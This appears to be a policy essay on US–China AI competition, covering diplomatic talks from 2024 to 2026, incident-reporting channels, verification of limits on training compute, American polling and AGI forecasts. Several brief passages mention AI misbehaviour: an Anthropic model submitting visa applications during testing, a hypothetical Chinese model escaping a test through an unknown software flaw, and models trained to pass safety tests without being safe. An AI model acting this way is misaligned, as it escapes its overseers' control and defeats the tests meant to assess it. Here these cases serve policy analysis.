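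This account serves China's interests and ignores what the Chinese government does with AI at home, but it has some basis in fact. America restricts chip sales to much of the world, and its leaders say they want dominance. When Altman and Amodei argue that democracies should reach AGI first, Americans may think of safeguards against tyranny, while a Chinese official is likely to think of a foreign power that could dictate terms to China. Drexel's article would not reassure that official, since it recommends diplomacy on AI partly as a way to "rout China".

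### How each side could misread the other

The two governments' terms are easy to mistranslate. Americans translate the Chinese term for general-purpose AI as AGI, and Chinese readers will naturally translate "Super Intelligence Force" using the Chinese word for superintelligence. Each translation makes the rival government sound more ambitious than its officials may have intended.

Much of the other evidence does little to distinguish between the possible aims. Suppose an American analyst gives a 30% chance that Beijing is sprinting towards AGI, then learns that China is building big data centres. If China would do that 95% of the time when sprinting and 90% of the time when it only wanted wider adoption, the analyst's estimate should rise to 31%. The analyst then learns that Beijing is holding its companies back from buying better chips. If that would happen 20% of the time in a sprint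 and 60% of the time otherwise, the estimate should fall to about 13%. These percentages are made up, but they show why a choice that would slow a sprint can be stronger evidence of Beijing's aims than a hundred data centres or speeches about leading the world.

Evidence of a Chinese sprint toward AGI would include Beijing pooling rival companies' chips in one project, buying foreign chips at any price, or moving leading researchers into secret work. A sudden end to open-weight releases would be more ambiguous, since fear of misuse or a need for revenue could also cause it. Chinese analysts, in turn, could watch for the US government funding frontier models directly or taking control of an AI company. Even this evidence would show only current policy. Both countries have companies that want AGI, so either government could adopt the goal before its rival could notice.

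A mistaken American belief that China is racing to build AGI could also lead China to start racing. If Washington acted on that belief by beginning a crash programme, Chinese leaders who had doubted that AGI was near might conclude that the Americans knew something they didn't, and start a programme of their own. The mistaken American assessment would then appear to have been correct.

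## The record of talks and what an agreement could verify

The American and Chinese governments could correct some of their mistakes about each other by talking, and they have discussed AI at several meetings since 2024. They have agreed on little, and none of it limits what either country can build.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Discussion of AI safety, with concern about China's misuse of AI | Discussion of AI's risks, with an objection to American restrictions |
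| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability" | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | The same |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military operations | AI must always remain under human control |

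### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed at a summit in California to start talks on the subject. The American delegation, from the White House and the State Department, wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official, also wanted to discuss American chip controls. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second session.

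Biden and Xi got further in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words, which makes it the firmest one in the record. It required little of either government, since neither leader is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and the statement included no way to verify compliance.

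Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the visit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry, while the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new consultation channels as uncertain.

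### The Washington summit

The next talks on AI took place in New York on 20 September 2026, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

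China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, but economic officials led this one. Bessent and He have the advantage of dealing directly with their leaders' priorities, but their role also ties AI safety to tariffs. If the trade truce is not renewed when it expires on 10 January 2027, the AI talks could end too.

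Trump and Xi endorsed the new arrangements at their Washington summit of 23–25 September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) called it an AI Dialogue and put the next exchange "in November". Both texts included a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese text added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

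The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese list of outcomes doesn't mention this and uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial, but it shows that one government's account of what both agreed needs checking against the other's.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw the working groups as a useful way to keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Beijing doesn't want the dialogue to replace wider negotiations. Three days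 after the summit, its foreign ministry said again that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

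The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would be the most important understanding on AI so far. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two other versions from the same interview, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

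The first of these promises would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the last covers only the decision to launch an operation, after which machines could choose every target.

The Chinese account contains none of the three. In the version from Xinhua, China's official news agency, Xi says that the countries should work together against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but he does not mention military decisions (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Xi had used almost the same phrase about human control in Washington two months earlier, so the phrase is weak evidence of anything new in Shenzhen.

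Beijing may still have agreed, since official accounts leave things out and Xi's phrase is compatible with what Bessent described. But in Lima both governments published the same commitment, while only Washington has done so for Shenzhen. Until Beijing confirms it, the Shenzhen understanding rests on an American official's description of a private conversation. The two leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could settle the matter by both publishing the commitment.

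### Whether the dialogue has met

By China's count, the dialogue met once, in New York, before the leaders had formally set it up. It is unclear whether it has met since. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, a bulletin from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent still described the dialogue as something the two countries were establishing, according to Shi and Liu (2026) in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*.

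Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, so officials may have discussed AI there. But on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced by 6 December that the session took place.

Nobody has publicly defined a reportable incident either. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out the gaps in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A Chinese participant in the negotiations had told it that the two sides left the details for November because time was short in September. The account wanted them to decide what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents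 to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report one.

Two events of 2026 show how hard it is to define which AI incidents the two countries should report to each other. An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, which was a failure of control but did no obvious harm to China. American companies also found weaknesses in internet cryptography that could matter a great deal to China, although nothing had escaped or malfunctioned. A definition based on loss of control would miss the cryptographic weaknesses. One based on danger to the other country would include them but not the visa applications, and would require Washington to tell Beijing about a discovery that American intelligence agencies might want to use.

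### Warnings and test methods

RAND's *Incentives for U.S.–China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) examines how each of the five security problems that Mitre identified would affect relations between the two countries. The case for cooperation is strongest where AGI threatens both governments, by escaping control or helping non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, and weakest where it would give one of them a new weapon or a larger share of world power. Sorting possible agreements this way is useful because it predicts which ones a government would want to cheat on.

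An agreement to warn of AI incidents would require little of either government, but each would have reasons to keep quiet, since silence avoids embarrassment and hides what its AI can do. Suppose a Chinese model broke out of a test by exploiting an unknown software flaw. Warning Washington would reveal the model's skill and perhaps the flaw too, so Beijing would gain from silence as long as the model stayed inside China. Once it reached American computers, the Americans would probably notice, and silence would make them suspect an attack. The agreement should therefore work best for accidents that cross the border and worst for near misses at home. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency, which is a good reason to begin with small incidents.

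Sharing test methods is also fairly safe. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government could cheat by withholding its best tests, or by using its rival's tests to train models that pass them without being safe. Neither would give it much military advantage. Some tests are themselves sensitive, though, because a good test of whether a model can help make biological weapons has to contain the knowledge that a weapon-maker needs.

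American officials can already download and test Chinese open-weight models without permission, as they did with Kimi K3, but Chinese officials can't do the same with closed American models, and can't test unreleased ones at all. Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would require more of both governments than exchanging methods does, since each would have to impose the requirements on its own companies.

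### Humans in military decisions

A government gains little by letting AI launch nuclear weapons, because it would give up control over the most important decision it could make. The exception is a government that fears a strike would kill its leaders before they could respond.

In conventional war, by contrast, a swarm of drones that waits for human approval will lose to an equally equipped swarm that doesn't. An enemy can also jam the radio link to the person in charge. Both armed forces would therefore be tempted to cheat during a war, and either could remove the requirement for human approval with a software update that satellites couldn't detect.

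Governments could also keep the promise in form only. If an officer has ten seconds to approve a list of 500 targets, a human is formally involved, but the machine has in effect made the decision. American policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Some naval guns already fire at incoming missiles automatically. An agreement that banned such defences would probably fail, so negotiators would have to define a "major" operation.

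Even an unverifiable promise could be useful. If an autonomous weapon started a clash by mistake, the government responsible could admit a violation and call off the attack without seeming to retreat under pressure. But neither side could safely slow down its forces on the assumption that the other had done the same.

### Limits on training

The most ambitious detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit far below today's largest runs. Owners of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and accept monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research that could make dangerous AI easier to build.

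If everyone else stopped work on AGI, a government that continued in secret for six months would have a six-month lead, which under the dominance doctrine could be worth more than anything else it owned. The United States could cheat on a larger scale because it has far more chips. If inspectors lost track of 1% of each country's computing power, they would miss about seven times as much in the United States as in China. But China might need to hide less, since it could start from stolen or published American work.

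The two governments would also disagree about when to stop. A freeze today would preserve America's lead in models and its much bigger lead in chips. Beijing might prefer a limit that let it catch up first, as in "AI 2040". MIRI's very low limit partly avoids this dispute because it would stop both countries well short of the frontier. It would also cost their companies far more.

### A joint project and shared gains

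In a joint project, the two countries would build AGI together and forbid anyone else to build it. Each would have staff inside the project, so neither would need satellites to monitor it. The danger is that either country could use what its researchers learned in a second, secret project at home. The country that was behind would learn more, and the leader could respond by keeping its best ideas and people out, which would leave the joint project behind the private ones. The host country could also seize the machines. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 proposed spreading atomic plants among several countries for this reason, and a joint project could split its chips between the two countries so that neither could run the finished system alone.

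Such a project seems unlikely while the US government restricts the rental of even a few hundred advanced chips to a Chinese company. It would also concentrate a great deal of power in one organisation, which should worry people who fear a coup by whoever controls AGI.

The countries could instead develop AGI separately and agree to share the gains, which would make racing less attractive. In RAND's model of the race, the winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and both countries lose 20 if either accelerates. Before subtracting that loss, a country gains 40 by accelerating. If the winner had to guarantee the loser 30 of the 100, the gain would be only 16, which is less than the loss of 20, so neither country would want to accelerate alone. But a country whose rival accelerated would still gain 16 by joining in, because it would lose the 20 either way.

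The obvious way to cheat on a treaty is to gain a decisive advantage and then ignore the terms, so the follower should ask for things that the leader can't take back. In the earlier example, the two countries dispute something worth 100, and war today is worth 40 to each. China could count on only 10 if it waited for the United States to get AGI. If the United States gave China another 35 that it could never take back, China could count on 45 and would have no reason to attack. The United States would keep 55, which is also more than the 40 it could expect from war.

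Some gains are easy to share permanently. Nobody can withdraw a published medicine or a design for a better solar panel, and America would struggle to recover chips and power stations in China without a war. A share of future income is much easier to cancel. The most valuable gift, a copy of the AGI, would be irreversible but would also give the follower everything it needed to build weapons. The follower could also cheat by taking the medicines and power stations and continuing to race. An agreement to share gains therefore probably needs some limit on development.

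### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Inspectors would start with the chips. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the high-bandwidth memory they use, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to a registered data centre. They could trace chips already sold by comparing sales records with owners' declarations.

Inspectors would then visit the data centres, but they wouldn't have to see every chip. Suppose a country had registered a million chips and secretly moved 20,000 of them. If inspectors asked to see 150 chips chosen at random from the register, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would also need the right to visit unregistered sites at short notice. Both governments would dislike this, since an inspector could steal secrets or note how best to sabotage the building. Inspectors who only read serial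 numbers would learn much less than those with access to the computers.

Satellite images and electricity records help to find undeclared data centres. A large one needs a substation, cooling equipment and months of construction, all visible from above. Satellite images are better for finding a site than for estimating how many chips it holds. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger ranged from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so images alone could not show whether a site that size had kept to a limit of 100,000.

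Then comes the hardest step, finding out what the chips compute. A registered data centre that answers questions for millions of customers could switch to a forbidden training run without changing its appearance. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check:

1. The chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data and code it used between snapshots.
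3. Inspectors choose some intervals at random and repeat the calculations on a computer they trust.
4. If the result doesn't match the next snapshot, the record is false.

To do this, inspectors would need to handle the developer's data and code, so they would have to use a computer that both countries trusted and neither could copy from. No treaty has used such a system. A simpler check relies on the links between chips. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results constantly, whereas a chatbot can run on a small group. Inspectors could let companies run finished models on small groups of chips while limiting the connections between groups. But companies now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding good answers. Most of that work is generating text, so from outside it looks a lot like serving customers.

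Whistleblowers could reveal violations that these other methods missed. If 200 people knew about a secret run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that nobody would is only 13%. Real secrets last longer than this calculation suggests because the people who work on them share loyalties and fears, so their decisions are not independent. Biopreparat, with its tens of thousands of employees, hid its scale from the West for more than 15 years. An American engineer who exposed a violation might lose a career but could expect support from journalists and members of Congress, while a Chinese engineer would risk prison. Both countries could promise to protect and resettle informants, but Washington would have good reason to expect fewer of them from China.

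### A worked example

Suppose a training run takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about the scale of the largest known runs of 2025. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and does useful work 40% of the time.

With 10,000 chips, the site completes 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so the run takes 125 million seconds, or about four years. A government in a race could hardly wait that long. With 100,000 chips, the run takes about five months.

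A faster run needs a larger site, which is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the smaller site draws 14 megawatts and the larger one draws 140, as much as a small city. Researchers outside China found the site at Horinger and estimated its size. It has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and could do the run in about six months.

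A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, as in MIRI's treaty, is 500 times smaller and much harder to check from outside. The site with 100,000 chips could exceed it in seven hours. Even 100 chips, using no more power than a supermarket, could exceed it in under ten months, which is why the treaty would monitor clusters that small. A group of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit, so inspectors who knew about every larger group could be fairly confident that nobody was breaking it.

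### What weakens the checks

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that, for language models, this requirement was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run would need about an eighth as many operations after two years. The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at this pace and that the newer chips are five times as fast and use twice as much power.

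| Run of equal ability | Operations | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, small site | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10,000 | 4 years | 14 MW |
| Today, large site | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 100,000 | 5 months | 140 MW |
| After two years of better methods | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10,000 | 6 months | 14 MW |
| The same, with newer chips | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,000 | 6 months | 5.6 MW |

In two years, then, a project that would have needed the power of a small city could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. A treaty would have to lower its limit regularly or slow the improvement in methods. MIRI's draft proposes both, but a ban on research is much harder to enforce than a ban on large data centres, because two researchers can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard and small experiments use few chips. If AI systems allowed under the treaty can do that research, a country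 could improve its methods without breaking any limit on training.

A government could also scatter the chips. If it divided 100,000 of them among 20 sites, each site would draw 7 megawatts and attract little attention. Slow connections between the sites would waste some of the computing power, but losing a fifth of it would lengthen a five-month training run to about six months. Such a project would be hard to find by satellite, though a register of chips would not depend on their location.

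The register would miss any chips that were never entered in it. If the $3 billion of chips that reportedly reached China through Malaysia were all Nvidia B300s, they could complete the run in under three months. That is probably an overestimate of the smuggling, but inspectors would still start without knowing how many chips were hidden in both countries, and they might never find them all. Old chips wear out and become outdated, so the problem would shrink after a few years if inspectors could track all new production.

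Inspectors have to catch a violation before it succeeds. If a five-month training run takes place in a new building, they have the construction period as well as the five months to detect it. If a registered data centre switches to secret training, they have only the five months, or a few weeks if the training starts from an existing model that already has most of the abilities it needs. In RAND's repeated game, cheating was worthwhile only if AGI was more likely than not to arrive before the rival responded, so every improvement in training methods makes cheating more tempting.

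Large training runs can in principle be verified while they need tens of thousands of chips, but they may not need that many for long. Governments could start by counting chips, without first settling their other disputes, but counting becomes harder the longer they wait. Nvidia and Huawei together will make more than seven million AI chips in 2026, and no international register records where they go.

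## Surveys, forecasts and domestic politics

An American president would need support at home for either a deal with China or a long, expensive race. Polls from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest that beating China is not voters' top priority, contrary to what politicians who argue against regulating AI often assume. The results depend a good deal on the question asked.

### What Americans want

Most Americans say US leadership in AI is important when the question mentions no trade-offs. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that spring, found that 72% rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 43% called it extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important. A news story could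 accurately report the Pew result as either 43% or 77%, and only the lower figure suggests less enthusiasm than RAND found.

The results change when people have to choose, as in the four questions in the table. One comes from a 2025 Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Another comes from a Fox News poll that Balara reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). The other two come from the polling firm Change Research, in *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* and in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

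| Poll | Who answered | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Voters, March 2025 | "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules, even if that makes AI riskier | 62% to 20% |
| Vigers and Lall | Adults, 2025 | Maintain rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
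| Balara | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, to manage the risks | Advance rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Lighter rules | Majority for stricter rules |

In the Gallup survey, 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most Americans therefore want a lead in AI and safety rules, and would choose the rules if they couldn't have both.

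Poll results also depend on wording. Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules, which makes caution sound like the status quo, and its question didn't mention China. Fox News's question did, and about twice as large a share chose faster development. The two polls differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that mentioning China matters. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, reported some years ago that the prospect of China leading in AI can reduce support for restrictions, but even then only a minority wanted rapid development.

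Support for a ban on advanced AI can depend more on the alternative a survey offers than on China. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June about a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The same survey could therefore be cited as evidence that Americans want a ban or that they don't.

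The most slanted question is in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult ran among 750 Republican voters in May for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The question described Trump negotiating an agreement with China that would "force them to agree to American rules" on AI, keep AI away from nuclear weapons and let America set the global standard, and 77% were in favour. It mentioned nothing that America would give up, so the result doesn't show that Republicans would support a deal that Beijing might sign. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 49% of Republicans supported coordinating safety standards even with allies.

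Advocacy groups paid for several of these polls, but their funding can't explain the whole pattern. One of the largest majorities for safety came from Gallup's poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China. The pattern also holds among people who have heard the other side. For *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults the best arguments for and against regulation, which experts from both sides had reviewed. People found the argument that regulation harms innovation fairly persuasive, but majorities in both parties still supported five regulatory proposals then before Congress.

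A more serious weakness of all these polls is that none of the questions in the table gave the size of either risk. Someone who accepts that China "might take the lead" may be picturing lost sales, while a supporter of the dominance doctrine is picturing foreign rule. Many respondents are also wrong about who is ahead. Pew found that 36% think China is more advanced in developing AI and only 12% think America is, although American models have led throughout. It is hard to say how knowing this would change what they want, since some might worry less and others might decide that the American lead was worth protecting.

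### How much voters care

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of those polled, 64% said AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

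Neither party has a clear lead on AI. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in a *New York Times*/Siena poll earlier that month.

Republican politicians who treat AI rules like any other business regulation may be misjudging their own voters. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 61% of Republicans worried more about too much regulation of business than too little, but on AI, 62% worried about too little. Democrats are still more alarmed than Republicans. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*.

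### Chinese and expert opinion

Surveys find far more enthusiasm for AI in China than in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole, which probably inflates the Chinese figure.

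Self-censorship is a further problem, which researchers have tried to measure with list experiments. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019) found that support for the Chinese government was about 25 percentage points lower in a list experiment than under direct questioning.

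Giving an opinion of a chatbot is much less sensitive than giving one of the government, so Chinese enthusiasm for AI products may well be sincere. But we can infer little from it about whether people there would accept slower progress for the sake of safety, or a deal with Washington. Those are questions of national policy, and there appears to be no published Chinese polling on them. Even honest answers would matter less politically than in America, because Chinese leaders don't face voters.

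Expert surveys also barely cover the race itself. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In aggregate, they forecast a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The closest question to racing was whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, and the researchers disagreed. Both the technology and their views have probably changed a lot since.

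### Forecasts and the case for urgency

Well-informed people still disagree about when AGI will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel abandoned an earlier view that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

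The record of past forecasts favours the shorter estimates. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, did about as badly as the public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, and expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

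High benchmark scores and revenue do not amount to AGI, however. AI can practise mathematics with constant feedback because a computer can check proofs, but it may learn more slowly in fields where good work is hard to tell from bad. RAND also overestimated China's progress when it forecast that China would draw level in 2025.

A belief that AGI is near makes both racing and a deal more attractive. Suppose that, if AGI arrives within three years, a crash programme would be worth 40 to the United States and an agreement with China would be worth 60. Suppose also that both are worthless otherwise, and that each has downsides of 5 in money, lost trade and political trouble. For an official who sees a 5% chance of AGI within three years, the expected benefits are 2 for the programme and 3 for the agreement, so the official should pursue neither. At a 20% chance, about what the relatively sceptical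 Erdil gives, the expected benefits are 8 and 12, and either option is better than waiting.

Amadori and colleagues note that the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will progress but disagree about whether anyone could control the result. A politician who is convinced that AGI is close might therefore become either a hawk or an advocate of a treaty. Short timelines give some reason to race, because America's lead in chips should last through this decade and there would be less time to negotiate, but they also make the danger from hurrying more immediate.

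### Whether regulation loses the race

Opponents of AI regulation have used China as an argument at least since 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the moratorium never became law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight for speed and expects speed to make it secure. He argues that this reasoning depends on three assumptions and that all three are false.

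The first is that speed secures a lasting lead. Abiri answers that AI capabilities spread quickly, and cites a measure on which the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. The best reply is that American companies keep renewing their lead. Each model loses its advantage within months, but by then they usually have a better one. If what matters is who is ahead when AGI arrives, a lead they have to keep renewing would be enough.

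The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation a lot. Abiri points out that companies report benefits from clear rules, and that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. But BYD is Chinese, which makes the example less reassuring to Americans. Much of the research on regulation and innovation also concerns pollution, where the rules come in slowly and the technology is mature.

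Abiri's case is stronger if we distinguish rules that delay releases from rules that slow research. A 30-day safety review before every release would make each American model a month late, but it would shorten the US lead by a month only once. The loss might be smaller, because a company could keep using the model for its own research during the review. A rule that made research 10% slower would 
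take 1.2 months off the lead every year and use up a seven-month lead in about six years. The risk of losing the lead to China is therefore a far better argument against rules that slow research than against release reviews. China has also required companies to register many public chatbots with the authorities before launch since 2023, mainly to control the chatbots' output, and its companies are still in the race.

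The third assumption is that developing AI faster makes a country safer. Abiri expects deregulation to make America more exposed to cyberattacks and misinformation soon, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control. Defenders of speed can fairly answer that American rules don't bind Chinese companies. If a Chinese open-weight model can help a terrorist make a virus, a strict American law on models won't prevent that. This is a good argument for better defences and an agreement with China, but not for letting American companies add to the danger.

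### The slowdowns of 2026

When Amodei, Musk and Altman backed a slowdown in September 2026, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both brought up China. ABC News reports that Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but worried about losing America's edge. He proposed gathering the companies to "work this out together in the same room."

AI companies that agree with each other to slow down risk breaking American antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal pact by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. A court would need evidence of an agreement, and executives who voice the same opinion haven't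 necessarily made one.

Whatever its outcome, the suit discourages the kind of cooperation that would help most. A company that would slow down if its rivals did can't safely ask them to promise to do so. Amodei had requested a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Companies can lawfully lobby for a law that would slow all of them down, which may be their safest option.

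Anthropic then slowed down unilaterally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated from a model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

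The estimated delay of two or three days is about 1% of a seven-month lead, so nobody can seriously claim that the pause gave China the lead. The estimate also implies that the pause did very little to slow AI down, presumably because the other companies carried on working and Anthropic continued its own research. The value of the pause depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks and on whether anyone copies it.

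### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected in its headline that the ban "would criminalize today's AI." In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Congress had passed neither measure as of early December.

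Public opinion gives the bill some support. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligence. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they control it. But people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and the same voters strongly preferred safety standards to a ban when they could choose.

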